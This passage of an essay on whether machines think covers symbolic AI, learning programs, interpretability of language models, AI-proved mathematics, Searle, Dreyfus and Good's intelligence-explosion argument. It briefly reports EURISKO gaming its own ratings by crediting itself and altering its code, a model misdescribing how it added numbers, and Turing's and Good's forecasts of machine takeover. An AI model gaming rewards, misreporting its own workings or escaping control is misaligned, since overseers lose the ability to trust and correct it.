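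The last forecast was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs. It has never come true as written. Psychologists did adopt much of the vocabulary of information processing in the 1960s and 1970s, and a generous reader could say that any theory using it fulfills the forecast, but that would make the forecast very easy to fulfill.

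The missed dates made the predictions easy for critics such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to attack. They suggest that the authors misjudged how hard the problems were and how long solving them would take, but they don't refute the view that thinking is information processing. That view could be true even if the right programs took a century to write.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

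Newell and Simon stated their view precisely in 1976, in their lecture for the Turing Award, the main prize in computing: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." A symbol is a physical pattern, such as a mark on paper or a group of magnetic states, that can stand for something else. Symbols combine into structures called expressions, which the system can create, copy, change and destroy. By general intelligent action, they meant behavior as flexible as a person's and suited to the system's goals.

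"Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system could become generally intelligent if someone organized it in the right way. An ordinary computer is a symbol system in Newell and Simon's sense, so any intelligent computer program, even one that looks nothing like the Logic Theorist, would support this claim. Searle's Chinese room is an attack on it, if intelligence requires understanding. "Necessary" is the riskier claim because it implies that anything with general intelligence, including the human brain, will turn out on analysis to work by manipulating symbols. Newell and Simon insisted that theirs was an empirical hypothesis that evidence could refute.

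### The first programs that improved themselves

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote the best-known early learning program, which played checkers. It looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached by adding up features such as the number of pieces and control of the center, each multiplied by a weight. If the score of the current position differed from the score after looking ahead, the program adjusted the weights to bring the two closer. One copy kept adjusting its weights while it played against a copy with fixed weights. When the adjusting copy proved better, the other took over its weights, and play resumed.

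Samuel reported in 1959 that after eight to ten hours of this, the program played better than he did. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, a strong player whom the publicity described as a master. But Nealey won a rematch, and in 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against two contenders for the world championship. The program never improved its method of learning, which could only reweight features from a list that Samuel had written. He wanted it to invent new features, but admitted that he had no satisfactory way to make it do so.

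Douglas Lenat tried to get past this limit with AM, his 1976 program at Stanford. AM started with about 115 simple concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 heuristics for finding interesting new ones. One heuristic was to look at extreme cases. After AM arrived at multiplication and then divisors, it looked for numbers with very few divisors and found the primes, which have exactly two. It also conjectured that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, which Christian Goldbach had proposed in 1742. AM only checked examples and did not prove any of its conjectures.

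AM then produced fewer and fewer interesting ideas, because its heuristics suited sets and simple arithmetic and its concepts had moved further from these. Lenat concluded that a program must improve its heuristics as well. He built a successor, EURISKO, in which heuristics could alter other heuristics. EURISKO designed the fleets that Lenat used to win a national tournament of a space-battle game in 1981 and again, under changed rules, in 1982.

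This comes closer to recursive self-improvement than anything Samuel did, but Lenat still went through the results every twelve hours or so and removed heuristics he thought were bad. He credited himself with about 60 per cent of the first victory and the program with about 40 per cent. Some of EURISKO's changes raised ratings without improving the program. One heuristic gained a high rating by adding its own name to the list of creators of other valuable heuristics. Lenat had to stop the program from changing part of its code.

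In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna found that Lenat's general account of AM did not match the details elsewhere in his thesis, and that some of the most impressive discoveries seemed to depend on special-purpose steps. That same year Lenat and John Seely Brown argued that AM had succeeded because it stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small random change to such a program often gives another meaningful mathematical idea, while the same kind of change to a long program, or to a heuristic, usually gives nonsense. If this explanation is right, much of AM's early progress came from a lucky match between Lisp and mathematics, and there was no reason to expect that progress to continue. Lenat decided that programs lacked common sense, and began writing down millions of everyday facts by hand.

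### What learned networks replaced

In the 1980s many companies used expert systems, programs made of rules that engineers had drawn from interviews with specialists. These worked in narrow fields but failed on cases the rules did not cover, and each new rule could conflict with old ones. Meanwhile other researchers pursued the Dartmouth proposal's third topic, networks of artificial neurons. These networks, like today's language models, have no written rules, only numbers that are adjusted during training. In 2012 researchers entered a network with about 60 million of these numbers in a contest to recognize objects in photographs. The right answer was missing from its top five guesses 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the next best entry. Networks soon became the standard method for speech recognition and translation as well.

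People never learned to write by hand a program that recognizes a cat. Instead, they wrote programs that learn, much as Turing had suggested with his child machine, and supplied far more computing power and data. This undercut an assumption McCarthy and his colleagues made in the Dartmouth proposal, that the main obstacle was people's inability to write the programs, more than any lack of computing power. The proposal's conjecture also suggested that somebody would first describe intelligence precisely, but this proved unnecessary.

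Much of the early view survived. Chess and Go programs still search ahead, using a neural network to judge positions, and reasoning models still work step by step. The claim that thinking is a kind of information processing also survived, because it never depended on who writes the program. But the need for symbols came into doubt, since the individual numbers in a neural network do not stand for anything on their own.

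### Looking for steps inside a language model

The question for the process view is then whether a trained network carries out anything like the steps that Newell and Simon wrote by hand. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published evidence that it sometimes does.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or piece of a word, and later layers read and update that list. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to know which words an activation partway up the stack disposes the model to say, now or later. For each layer they calculated how a slight change to the activation h changes the final layer, at the same position and at every later one. Averaging this over 1,000 texts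 gave a table, J, which removes effects peculiar to one context. They could then read any activation with a single formula:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the table the model uses to turn its final activation into word scores, and softmax converts the scores into proportions. The result is a ranked list of words. Each word also corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so the researchers could replace one word in an activation with another.

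Researchers gave the model a sentence beginning "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but it showed up in the middle layers. When they replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, a swap produced the matching new answer 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5, and 70 per cent in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth. This suggests that the model works out the animal first and then the legs, rather than that the direction for "spider" simply contains some of the direction for "8". For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in that order.

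These words account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, and the model does much of its work without them. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" among these words for a Spanish passage, and asked the model to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Yet when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Suppressing the ten strongest words at each position reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected simple classification. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to global workspace theory, which holds that the human brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

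Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond, including Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they and their colleagues point out that at any moment a few words score very high and the rest hardly at all, as one would expect from a continuous system imitating discrete symbols. This gives Newell and Simon's view some support. But a symbol system also needs to arrange symbols into expressions. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same symbols, and a ranked list of words can't distinguish them. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows which concepts are present but not how the model binds them together. The finding therefore supports the general claim that intermediate steps contribute to the result,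 but it doesn't settle whether symbol structures are necessary.

It is also unclear how widely the finding holds. Neel Nanda, who leads a team doing similar research at Google DeepMind, repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He reproduced several of the results and calls the evidence for some kind of working memory overwhelming. But he could not replicate the arithmetic result, and on two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate word. He suspects that his questions were too easy or that the model was too weak. The arithmetic and two-step experiments bear most directly on the idea of thinking as a process, so for now the best evidence comes from one company's study of its own models.

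Examining internal workings matters more for these models than it did for Simon's students, whose spoken accounts he used as evidence of how they thought. Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier work by the same Anthropic group on how a language model adds two numbers. When asked, the model described a method that had little to do with the one it had used.

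## The view that machines do not think

People who deny that machines think usually make one of three claims. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that a computing machine originates nothing, because it does only what people know how to order it to do. John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer handles symbols without understanding them. Hubert Dreyfus argued from 1965 that human skill doesn't consist of following rules, so programs made of rules would never match it. Different evidence bears on each claim. A machine proving a new theorem, for instance, would count heavily against Lovelace's claim but hardly at all against Searle's.

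### Lovelace's objection

Lovelace was writing about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She translated an article about it by the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea and added notes longer than the article. In the last note she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the Engine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what we know how to order it to do. It could follow a mathematical analysis but could not anticipate any mathematical truth. She still expected a lot from it, and suggested in the same notes that it might compose music if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a suitable form.

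The best argument for the view that machines do not think is that a program only works out the consequences of what people put into it. We credit an astronomer, not the telescope, with a discovery, and on this view we should credit the programmer with what the program finds.

Turing agreed that Lovelace had no evidence of machines that could think for themselves, but this did not show that such machines were impossible. The Analytical Engine was universal, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any digital computer that could originate things. Some people said that a machine never does anything really new. Turing replied that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from something they were taught. He also disputed the claim that machines never surprise us, saying that they often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated carelessly.

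Turing's reply that machines surprise him is weak, since dice surprise us too. His much better reply is that the objection wrongly assumes that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. Mathematicians spend most of their time working out consequences, and we call those who do it well original. Learning machines weaken the objection further, because people may know how to order a machine to learn without knowing how to order it to do what it has learned.

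### Open problems as a test

Open mathematical problems are a good test of Lovelace's claim, because nobody could have given the machine the answer. But a problem that people think is open may already have been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found the solutions in existing papers, as The Decoder reported in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, had marked them as open only because he did not know of a solution.

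Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, designed a test that avoids this mistake. For *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom chose 68 problems that he considered significant and difficult, and that had no known solution in August 2026. Each model had one attempt at each problem, which ended after $300 of spending or 72 hours of work. It had an offline library of papers but no internet access. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so that a separate program could check every step.

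GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra solved five in less systematic attempts with larger budgets, which brought the total cost to more than $220,000. Having to write in Lean probably lowers the scores. An OpenAI model's written proof settling another Erdős problem took 18 pages, but a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from some source by 29 October, many of them from a single release by OpenAI.

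That release, on 6 October 2026, contained 722 manuscripts by an unnamed model that OpenAI has not made public. The manuscripts cover 372 problems or groups of related results, out of about 4,000 problems the company gave the model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent.

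### How much of the release outsiders have checked

Outsiders have checked only part of the release. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) notes that OpenAI estimates roughly 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. Anyone with enough computing power can check these proofs in Lean. A successful check shows that the statement written in Lean is true, but a person must still confirm that it means the same as the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed this for the release.

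This concern has arisen in practice. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the solution's Lean code did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's, according to *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times.

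People have to check results that lack Lean proofs, and some of these results have already failed. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error that invalidated a construction, and the other two relied on that construction. The company revised 14 more. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an automatic checking tool found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived revision.

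In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the proofs to be right or fixable and some to contain errors that may be serious. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* report, experts had still not verified the proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. One number theorist whose work the proof simplifies was not sure anyone understood it.

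Nobody seems to have published a count of the results that outside experts have confirmed. By late November, between a third and 42 per cent of the main results had proofs that a computer could check, and the status of most of the others was uncertain.

A famous result from another company has better support. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that, with Claude's help, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. His proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the organization that develops Lean said that it had run the proof through its checker and had "full confidence" in it, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

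### What is left of Lovelace's claim

Lovelace's claim, as she worded it, does not hold for these machines. One exception is enough to refute a claim about what machines can never do, and Epoch's test provides at least two. Nobody knew how to order a computer to solve those problems, and a machine that proves an open conjecture has anticipated a mathematical truth.

One can still argue that people supply the concepts and machines only use them. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely a victory for human mathematics, because it builds on structures that people created. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) gives this view some support. Xie used AI to read the proofs for 38 of the 372 groups of results in OpenAI's release, mostly on famous problems, and to search for earlier versions of their ideas. Some ideas appeared new. Many others combined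 known methods, for instance by applying a theorem about computer circuits to a question in number theory. Xie identified no new foundational theory. These judgments are provisional, because the searches were incomplete and Xie did not verify the proofs.

But human mathematicians also build on other people's structures, and we don't usually deny them credit for it. If originality required founding a new field, hardly anyone would be original. It would matter more if machines never chose their own questions, but the evidence on that is unclear. According to Infobae, several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some questions in the release were too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. They suspect the model came up with them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

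Mathematicians who use these systems have begun to give them credit. In August 2026, 25 per cent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged some use of AI, and 6 per cent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. OpenAI went further in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and said that its model had generated the arguments and that claiming human authorship would misrepresent their origin. The company benefits from saying so, and outsiders can't see everything its staff did.

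### The Chinese room

A proof can be correct without anyone understanding it. In November five physicists accepted a Lean proof by an OpenAI model that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official prize problem excludes this weak kind of result. The physicists said they "do not claim to fully understand" the model's 1,147-page written version, as Mint reported in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Lean's checker didn't understand the proof either; it only applied fixed rules to symbols. Searle thought the same of every computer program, which would include the model that found the proof.

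Searle's original target was a set of programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale. One story concerned a man whose hamburger arrives burned to a crisp, and who storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, a program could answer no, though the story doesn't say so, because it had a stored outline of what usually happens in restaurants. Some people said that such a program understood the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) Searle replied with a thought experiment:

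1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing. He doesn't know it, but these are an outline like Schank's, a story and some questions about the story.
2. A rule book in English tells him how to match the symbols by their shapes and which ones to pass back. The symbols he passes back are answers to the questions.
3. The rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's.
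4. He still understands no Chinese, although he has done everything that a computer running the program would do.
5. So running the program is not enough for understanding, and a computer that runs it does not understand the story either.

Searle later argued more generally that a program consists only of rules for handling symbols by their form, while minds grasp meanings. He concluded that no program is enough for a mind, because form alone is not enough for meaning. The Chinese room is meant to establish that last premise, which is the one most critics reject. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he considered the brain a biological machine, but he denied that a machine could think merely by running the right program.

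The best-known answer is the systems reply. It holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle responded by imagining that the man memorizes the rules, does all the work in his head and walks around outdoors. He argued that the whole system would then be inside the man, who still would not know which symbol means "hamburger".

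This response fails. It shows again that the man doesn't understand Chinese, which the systems reply already accepts, but the process he carries out might understand it, just as a computer can run a program it does not resemble. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett also complained that the story misleads us about scale. LLaMa, for example, needs about two arithmetic operations for each of its 405 billion adjustable numbers to produce one word or piece of a word. At one operation a second, the man would need more than 25,000 years to do the same. We have little reason to trust our intuitions about what such a process could understand. But defenders of the systems reply still have to explain why the system understands. They can't just point to its good answers, because Searle argues that good answers are not enough.

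The robot reply is that the room lacks contact with the world. If we put the computer inside a robot with cameras and moving parts, its symbol for a hamburger would be connected to real hamburgers. Searle answered that this concedes that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagined the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols now come from a camera and others move the robot's arms, but the man doesn't know this and still understands nothing. This second argument has the same flaw as his answer to the systems reply, because it infers what the whole robot understands from what the man understands.

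His remark about the concession is fair, and it matters for present systems. If meaning depends on contact with the world, we have more reason to attribute understanding to a model that processes images and acts on them than to one that has only processed text, though Searle would attribute it to neither.

Searle also compared simulated thinking to a simulated storm, which doesn't make anyone wet. But a simulated addition gives a real sum, and a simulated proof, if valid, is a proof. The disagreement is about whether simulating understanding produces real understanding, as it does with addition, or not, as with a storm. New experiments are unlikely to settle this, because Searle would see even the intermediate concepts that Anthropic's researchers found inside Claude as more symbols.

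### Jefferson's demand for feeling

Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon in Manchester, said in a 1949 lecture that he would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols". It would also have to know that it had written the sonnet.

Turing answered that if we insist on this kind of certainty, we can't be sure that other people think either. The only way to know for certain that a machine or a person feels is to be that machine or person. In practice we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

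Turing suggested giving the machine an oral examination, as teachers do to find out whether a student understands something or has only memorized it. He imagined an examiner asking a machine that had written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, and the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss answers like these as an easy trick.

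An examination of this kind tests whether the machine understands the poem, but not whether the machine felt anything while writing it. Turing also left out one of our reasons for believing that other people have feelings. Besides observing what they do and say, we know that they have brains like ours and share our ancestry. A computer has neither, so we can doubt that a machine has feelings without doubting that other people do.

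Language models strengthen Jefferson's point in one respect. They have been trained on countless human descriptions of grief and pleasure, and they could write convincingly about both whether or not they felt anything, so their words are weaker evidence of feeling than a person's. But this is not evidence that they feel nothing, and Jefferson only asserted that no mechanism could feel. It is also unclear why thinking should require emotion. If a mathematician felt nothing while proving a theorem, we would still say that she had been thinking.

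### Dreyfus on rules and skill

Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and developed its argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He thought that AI researchers had misunderstood human skill. A good chess player, he said, first notices that one part of the board looks promising and only then counts through possible moves. Similarly, people usually see what matters in a situation without first listing every fact about it.

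Dreyfus also argued that rules can't explain this ability. Every rule has exceptions, so we need to know when it applies. If we use another rule to decide that, we need to know when the second rule applies, and so on without end. He thought people escape this regress because they are already involved in a situation, with bodies and needs that make some things important to them and others not.

Turing had discussed a similar argument in 1950, using the example of a traffic signal that shows red and green together. He agreed that nobody could write down rules for every such case but denied that this shows people are not machines. He distinguished rules of conduct, such as "stop at a red light", from laws of behavior, such as the fact that a man squeaks if you pinch him. A person without a complete set of rules of conduct could still obey laws of behavior in everything. We might also fail to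 find those laws. Turing had written a small program that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next answer from the earlier ones.

Dreyfus accepted that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but he denied that it must therefore work by following rules. A planet also obeys those laws without calculating its orbit. He was right, and this was a good criticism of the researchers he was attacking, who did want to write the rules down. Programs made of rules mostly failed in the way he described, most clearly the expert systems of the 1980s.

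In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus wrote that no program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 a program called MacHack beat him. He could reply that he was describing the programs of the time, not predicting what later ones would do. His account of how people play may be correct, but Deep Blue's later victory showed that a machine could reach the highest level without the kind of insight he described.

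The argument about rules mostly does not apply to systems that learn. A neural network follows rules for multiplying, adding and adjusting numbers, but nobody wrote it any rules about restaurants or traffic signals. This is close to what Turing meant by obeying laws of behavior without having rules of conduct.

In 1988 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart treated neural networks as a serious alternative to programs made of rules, but argued that a network would generalize as people do only if it shared our needs, desires and bodies. Language models are evidence against the strong form of this claim, because they handle ambiguous sentences and everyday situations well without a body. They can probably do this because they learn from text written by people who have bodies. A weaker form of the claim is still plausible. Systems without our bodies and needs may misjudge what matters in situations unlike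 their training, and researchers can test each new model for this.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In the best-known criticism of AI models in 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported that reasoning models could not follow a simple rule for long, though they seemed to have a good deal of judgment. This was almost the opposite of Dreyfus's criticism that machines could follow rules but lacked judgment.

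The researchers used four puzzles because they could make each one harder without changing its rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which the General Problem Solver could already solve with three discs. A tower of n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 discs and 1,023 for 10. The researchers asked models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 to list every move, and checked the lists with a program.

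Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, but worse on harder ones. Both failed completely beyond a certain puzzle size. As the reasoning models approached this point, they wrote less reasoning, although they had room to write more. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had fundamental limits in their reasoning.

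Alex Lawsen soon published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with the model Claude Opus as co-author. He later explained that it had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but it raised two good objections. First, some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the researchers counted the models' answers to them as failures. Under the rules, six or more pairs of people cannot all cross in a boat that holds three. Second, the models may have stopped because the lists of moves were too long, and some of their answers gave this reason. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, models solved a tower of 15 discs.

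Neither objection explains all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed on a solvable river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, but handled the 31 moves of a five-disc Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that its training data contained few examples of that crossing. Many textbooks include programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi, so a model that writes one may just be reproducing it from its training data.

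Small errors may explain more of the collapse than a limit on length or an inability to reason. A model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time will complete 31 moves without an error in 73 per cent of attempts, but 1,023 moves only about once in 29,000 attempts. Its accuracy would appear to collapse even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same. This doesn't explain the failures on short river crossings, and the errors are still partly a shortcoming of the models, since an ordinary computer program follows the same procedure without errors.

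Later experiments gave some support to each side. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles and found that models still had trouble with towers of about eight discs even when they could give the moves a few at a time, so length was not the only problem. But the models easily solved large river crossings once the researchers removed those that had no solution. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported a perfect solution for 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave a small language model the procedure, asked it for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers.

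The models in that experiment did not have to discover the method, so the experiment shows only that they can carry out a very long procedure when the system around them catches their errors. The proof checker Lean now catches errors in mathematics in a similar way. A model can make many mistakes while writing a 17-million-line proof, as long as Lean rejects each faulty step and the model finds another way to continue.

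## The view that machines designing machines would cause an intelligence explosion

A machine that can settle open problems in mathematics might also be able to solve problems in the design of machines. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine skilled enough at design would set off an intelligence explosion. His argument is three sentences long and skips an important step, which later writers have tried to supply. A 22-author paper published in September 2026 recasts the argument so that it no longer begins with a single ultraintelligent machine.

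### Turing on the radio

Turing predicted well before Good's paper that machines would overtake people. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) argued that machines could learn from experience. Once they had begun to think, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage we should expect them to take control, as Butler had suggested in *Erewhon*.

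Neither of Turing's reasons involves machines designing machines. A scholar who never died and had clever friends would learn a lot, but would not produce a series of better and better scholars. Turing had written in 1950 that a machine might help to make up its own programs, but in his talk he did not use that idea to explain why machines would overtake us. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject, credits Turing's talk with the prediction of a takeover and a 1959 paper by Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good had worked under Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War.

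### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wrote that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought anyone who managed that could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the cost, and a baby Newton for a little more money. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At this stage, Good wrote, there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science". He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

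Three years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the widely quoted version of this view. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good wrote that this would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion that left people far behind.

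Some of Good's contemporaries saw no point in the project. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that it was easier to construct human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary human abilities would be a waste of money. But he thought that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent machine at double the cost, and that its benefits would be far larger. He also discussed a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

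Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often leave this condition out when they quote him. It applies only to his claim about the last invention, since he expected the explosion whether or not the machine was docile. The condition is also strange, because we would have to trust the machine's advice on how to control it before we had any reliable way of doing so. Good does not explain how anyone would make the first machine docile.

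The paper opens with a bolder claim: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good offered little support for it. He valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, because it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He added that the value could be negative, since the machine might make people redundant. He also suggested that the machines might solve problems created by "microbes and men". These points suggest that the machine could help us survive, but they don't show that we would die out without it or that it has to come early.

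Good seems to have changed his mind. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in autobiographical notes in 1998 that "survival" should perhaps be "extinction". By then he thought international competition would keep people from stopping a takeover by machines.

In 1965 Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but he was partly right about the design. Most of his paper concerns a theory of how brains store meaning, from which he concluded that the machine would probably contain a very large artificial neural network, learn partly from rewards and punishments, and handle ordinary language with ease. Much of this is true of today's language models, but they do not use the miniature radio links he suggested for connecting the artificial neurons.

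### What "unquestionably" leaves out

Good's three sentences leave several steps unstated. A fuller version of the argument goes like this:

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be far better at it than any person.
3. The machine will therefore be able to design a machine better than itself.
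4. Someone will build the new machine and set it to design another, and so on.
5. The improvements will not become so small, or take so long, that the series stalls.
6. Machine intelligence will therefore rise rapidly to a level far beyond the first ultraintelligent machine.

Good defends the claim that a machine could design a better machine, but hardly mentions what happens after that. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that Good only implies that the process can repeat. Good says nothing in this passage about the size of later improvements. Part of his conclusion, that human intelligence would be left far behind, is true by the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. The claim that its successors would go much further, and quickly, still needs an argument.

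Making one improvement does not show that you can make many. An engineer who raises an engine's efficiency from 20 to 40 per cent has doubled it, but nobody can double it twice more, because no engine can be more than 100 per cent efficient. We know of no such limit just above human intelligence, but progress can also stall without one. For example, the discoveries of Douglas Lenat's program AM became less interesting the further it moved from the concepts its rules suited.

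In 1962, Good accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling that would limit machines to useful but uninspired work, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none. He had some doubt that people could build a brilliant machine, but no similar doubt about what it would achieve. An editor questioned how much it would achieve in a note added to Good's article, saying that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. Designing a much more intelligent machine could be such a problem.

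Another gap in the argument is that Good compares his machine with any one person, but large groups of people design computers, using tools and knowledge that others built up over decades. A machine that is a better engineer than anyone alive might still be less productive than a thousand good engineers. Running many copies of the machine could close this gap. Good expected machines to cooperate, and wrote in 1962 that if they communicated closely enough it would be "a matter of definition" whether we had one machine or several. But he did not use this in his argument.

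### Chalmers makes the assumption explicit

Academic philosophers mostly ignored Good's argument until David Chalmers examined it in detail. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

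1. There will be AI, before long and absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after and absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after and absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long and absent defeaters.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010 he said that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

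One of his reasons for expecting AI is that the brain is a machine, and that we will eventually be able to imitate any machine closely enough to reproduce its behavior. He argues that we can then get from AI to AI+ because we will probably create AI by a method we can extend. For example, if we make a program intelligent by training it, we can train it more or train it better. Ordinary human reproduction is different, since it produces new intelligent beings but gives us no obvious way to make them cleverer than their parents.

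Chalmers reconstructs Good's reasoning for the step from AI+ to AI++ as follows. If people design a machine more intelligent than themselves, it will be better than people at designing machines, so it will be able to design a machine more intelligent than the best one people can design. Since people designed the first machine, its successor will be more intelligent than it is. The same reasoning applies to the successor and every later machine.

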